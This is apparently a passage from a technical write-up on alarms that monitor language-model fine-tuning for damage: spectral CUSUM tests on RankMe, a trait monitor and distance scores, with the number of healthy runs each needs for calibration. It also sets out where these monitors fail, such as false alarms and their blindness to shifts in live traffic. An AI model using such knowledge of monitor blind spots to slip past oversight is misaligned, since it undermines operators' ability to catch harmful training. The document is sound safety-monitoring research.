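With an alarm only for falling rank, the most damaged model would have looked the healthiest. In the branch with repeated examples, the CUSUM for a fall in RankMe never raised an alarm. A high learning rate lowered RankMe when Wang subtracted the mean first, but without that step RankMe rose in two of the three seeds. Testing for both rises and falls solves the detection problem, and the direction of the alarm gives a clue to the cause, which is the main information the spectrum provides beyond the loss.

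### Why two healthy runs were not enough

Two healthy runs can't confirm the 0.5% false-alarm rate that Wang wanted for each test. If the runs are independent, an operator needs 598 new healthy runs without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that one test's rate is below 0.5%.

Checking the monitor as a whole takes much less data. The false-alarm limit for all ten tests together is 5%, and 59 healthy runs without an alarm would be enough to check it. At the speeds Wang reports, one GPU would finish 59 runs of this small model in less than a day. For a large model, where each run takes much more compute, even 59 may be too many.

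The first false alarm, at step 60, shows how the calibration failed. RankMe was 814.2 for the healthy test seed and 812.9 and 813.1 for the two healthy calibration seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test seed was therefore about 2.4 standard deviations above the calibration mean from the start. After subtracting 0.5, S grew by about 1.9 at each measurement. Thresholds in this experiment were between 12 and 20, so a false alarm was likely after 7 to 11 measurements, or about 60 to 110 steps.

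Wang later measured each run relative to its own value at the split. This removed the false alarm for that seed, but the other two seeds still had false alarms, after 140 and 240 steps. Healthy training also changes the spectrum over time, and two seeds are too few to show how much that change can vary.

Wang did not measure principal angles. A rotation alarm might well have fired in the healthy branches too, because Choudhary and colleagues found that the activation subspace kept moving throughout ordinary training.

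### The healthy data each alarm would need

Each of these alarms needs a different kind of reference data before an operator can trust its threshold.

| Alarm | Texts it reruns | Healthy data for the threshold | Examples of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 115 prompts | Harmless training runs of similar length | Dangerous runs with graded answers |
| Pairwise distances | At least 50 prompts, before and after | Updates known to be harmless | Not required |
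| Spectral CUSUM | 256 texts | Dozens of healthy training runs | Not required |

The trait monitor has the best results, but it was tested on only 12 independent harmless runs. It raised no false alarms in those runs, though the true rate per run could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. All 12 runs also used the same dataset of number sequences. For the distance score, 59 harmless updates without a false alarm would show that fewer than 5% of such updates cause one. Most operators don't have that many past updates, and artificial perturbations like Raju's may not resemble real updates.

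The healthy runs also have to match the training that the alarm will monitor. The classifier handled long Alpaca runs only after Nghiem and colleagues added a harmless 1,680-step run to its calibration data. An operator who planned a longer run, or switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning, would need new healthy runs to match.

Like any test on stored prompts, these alarms can't detect a change in what users send. Running them on live traffic instead would change their data requirements, and the distance score would no longer work because it needs the same prompts before and after.

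The operator can compute the trait averages and the spectrum from unmatched prompts, but both depend on the mix of topics, as the active subspace did in the earlier example of programming questions at night. To set a threshold, the operator would need healthy traffic that covers changes in that mix, so thousands of prompts from a single afternoon would not be enough.
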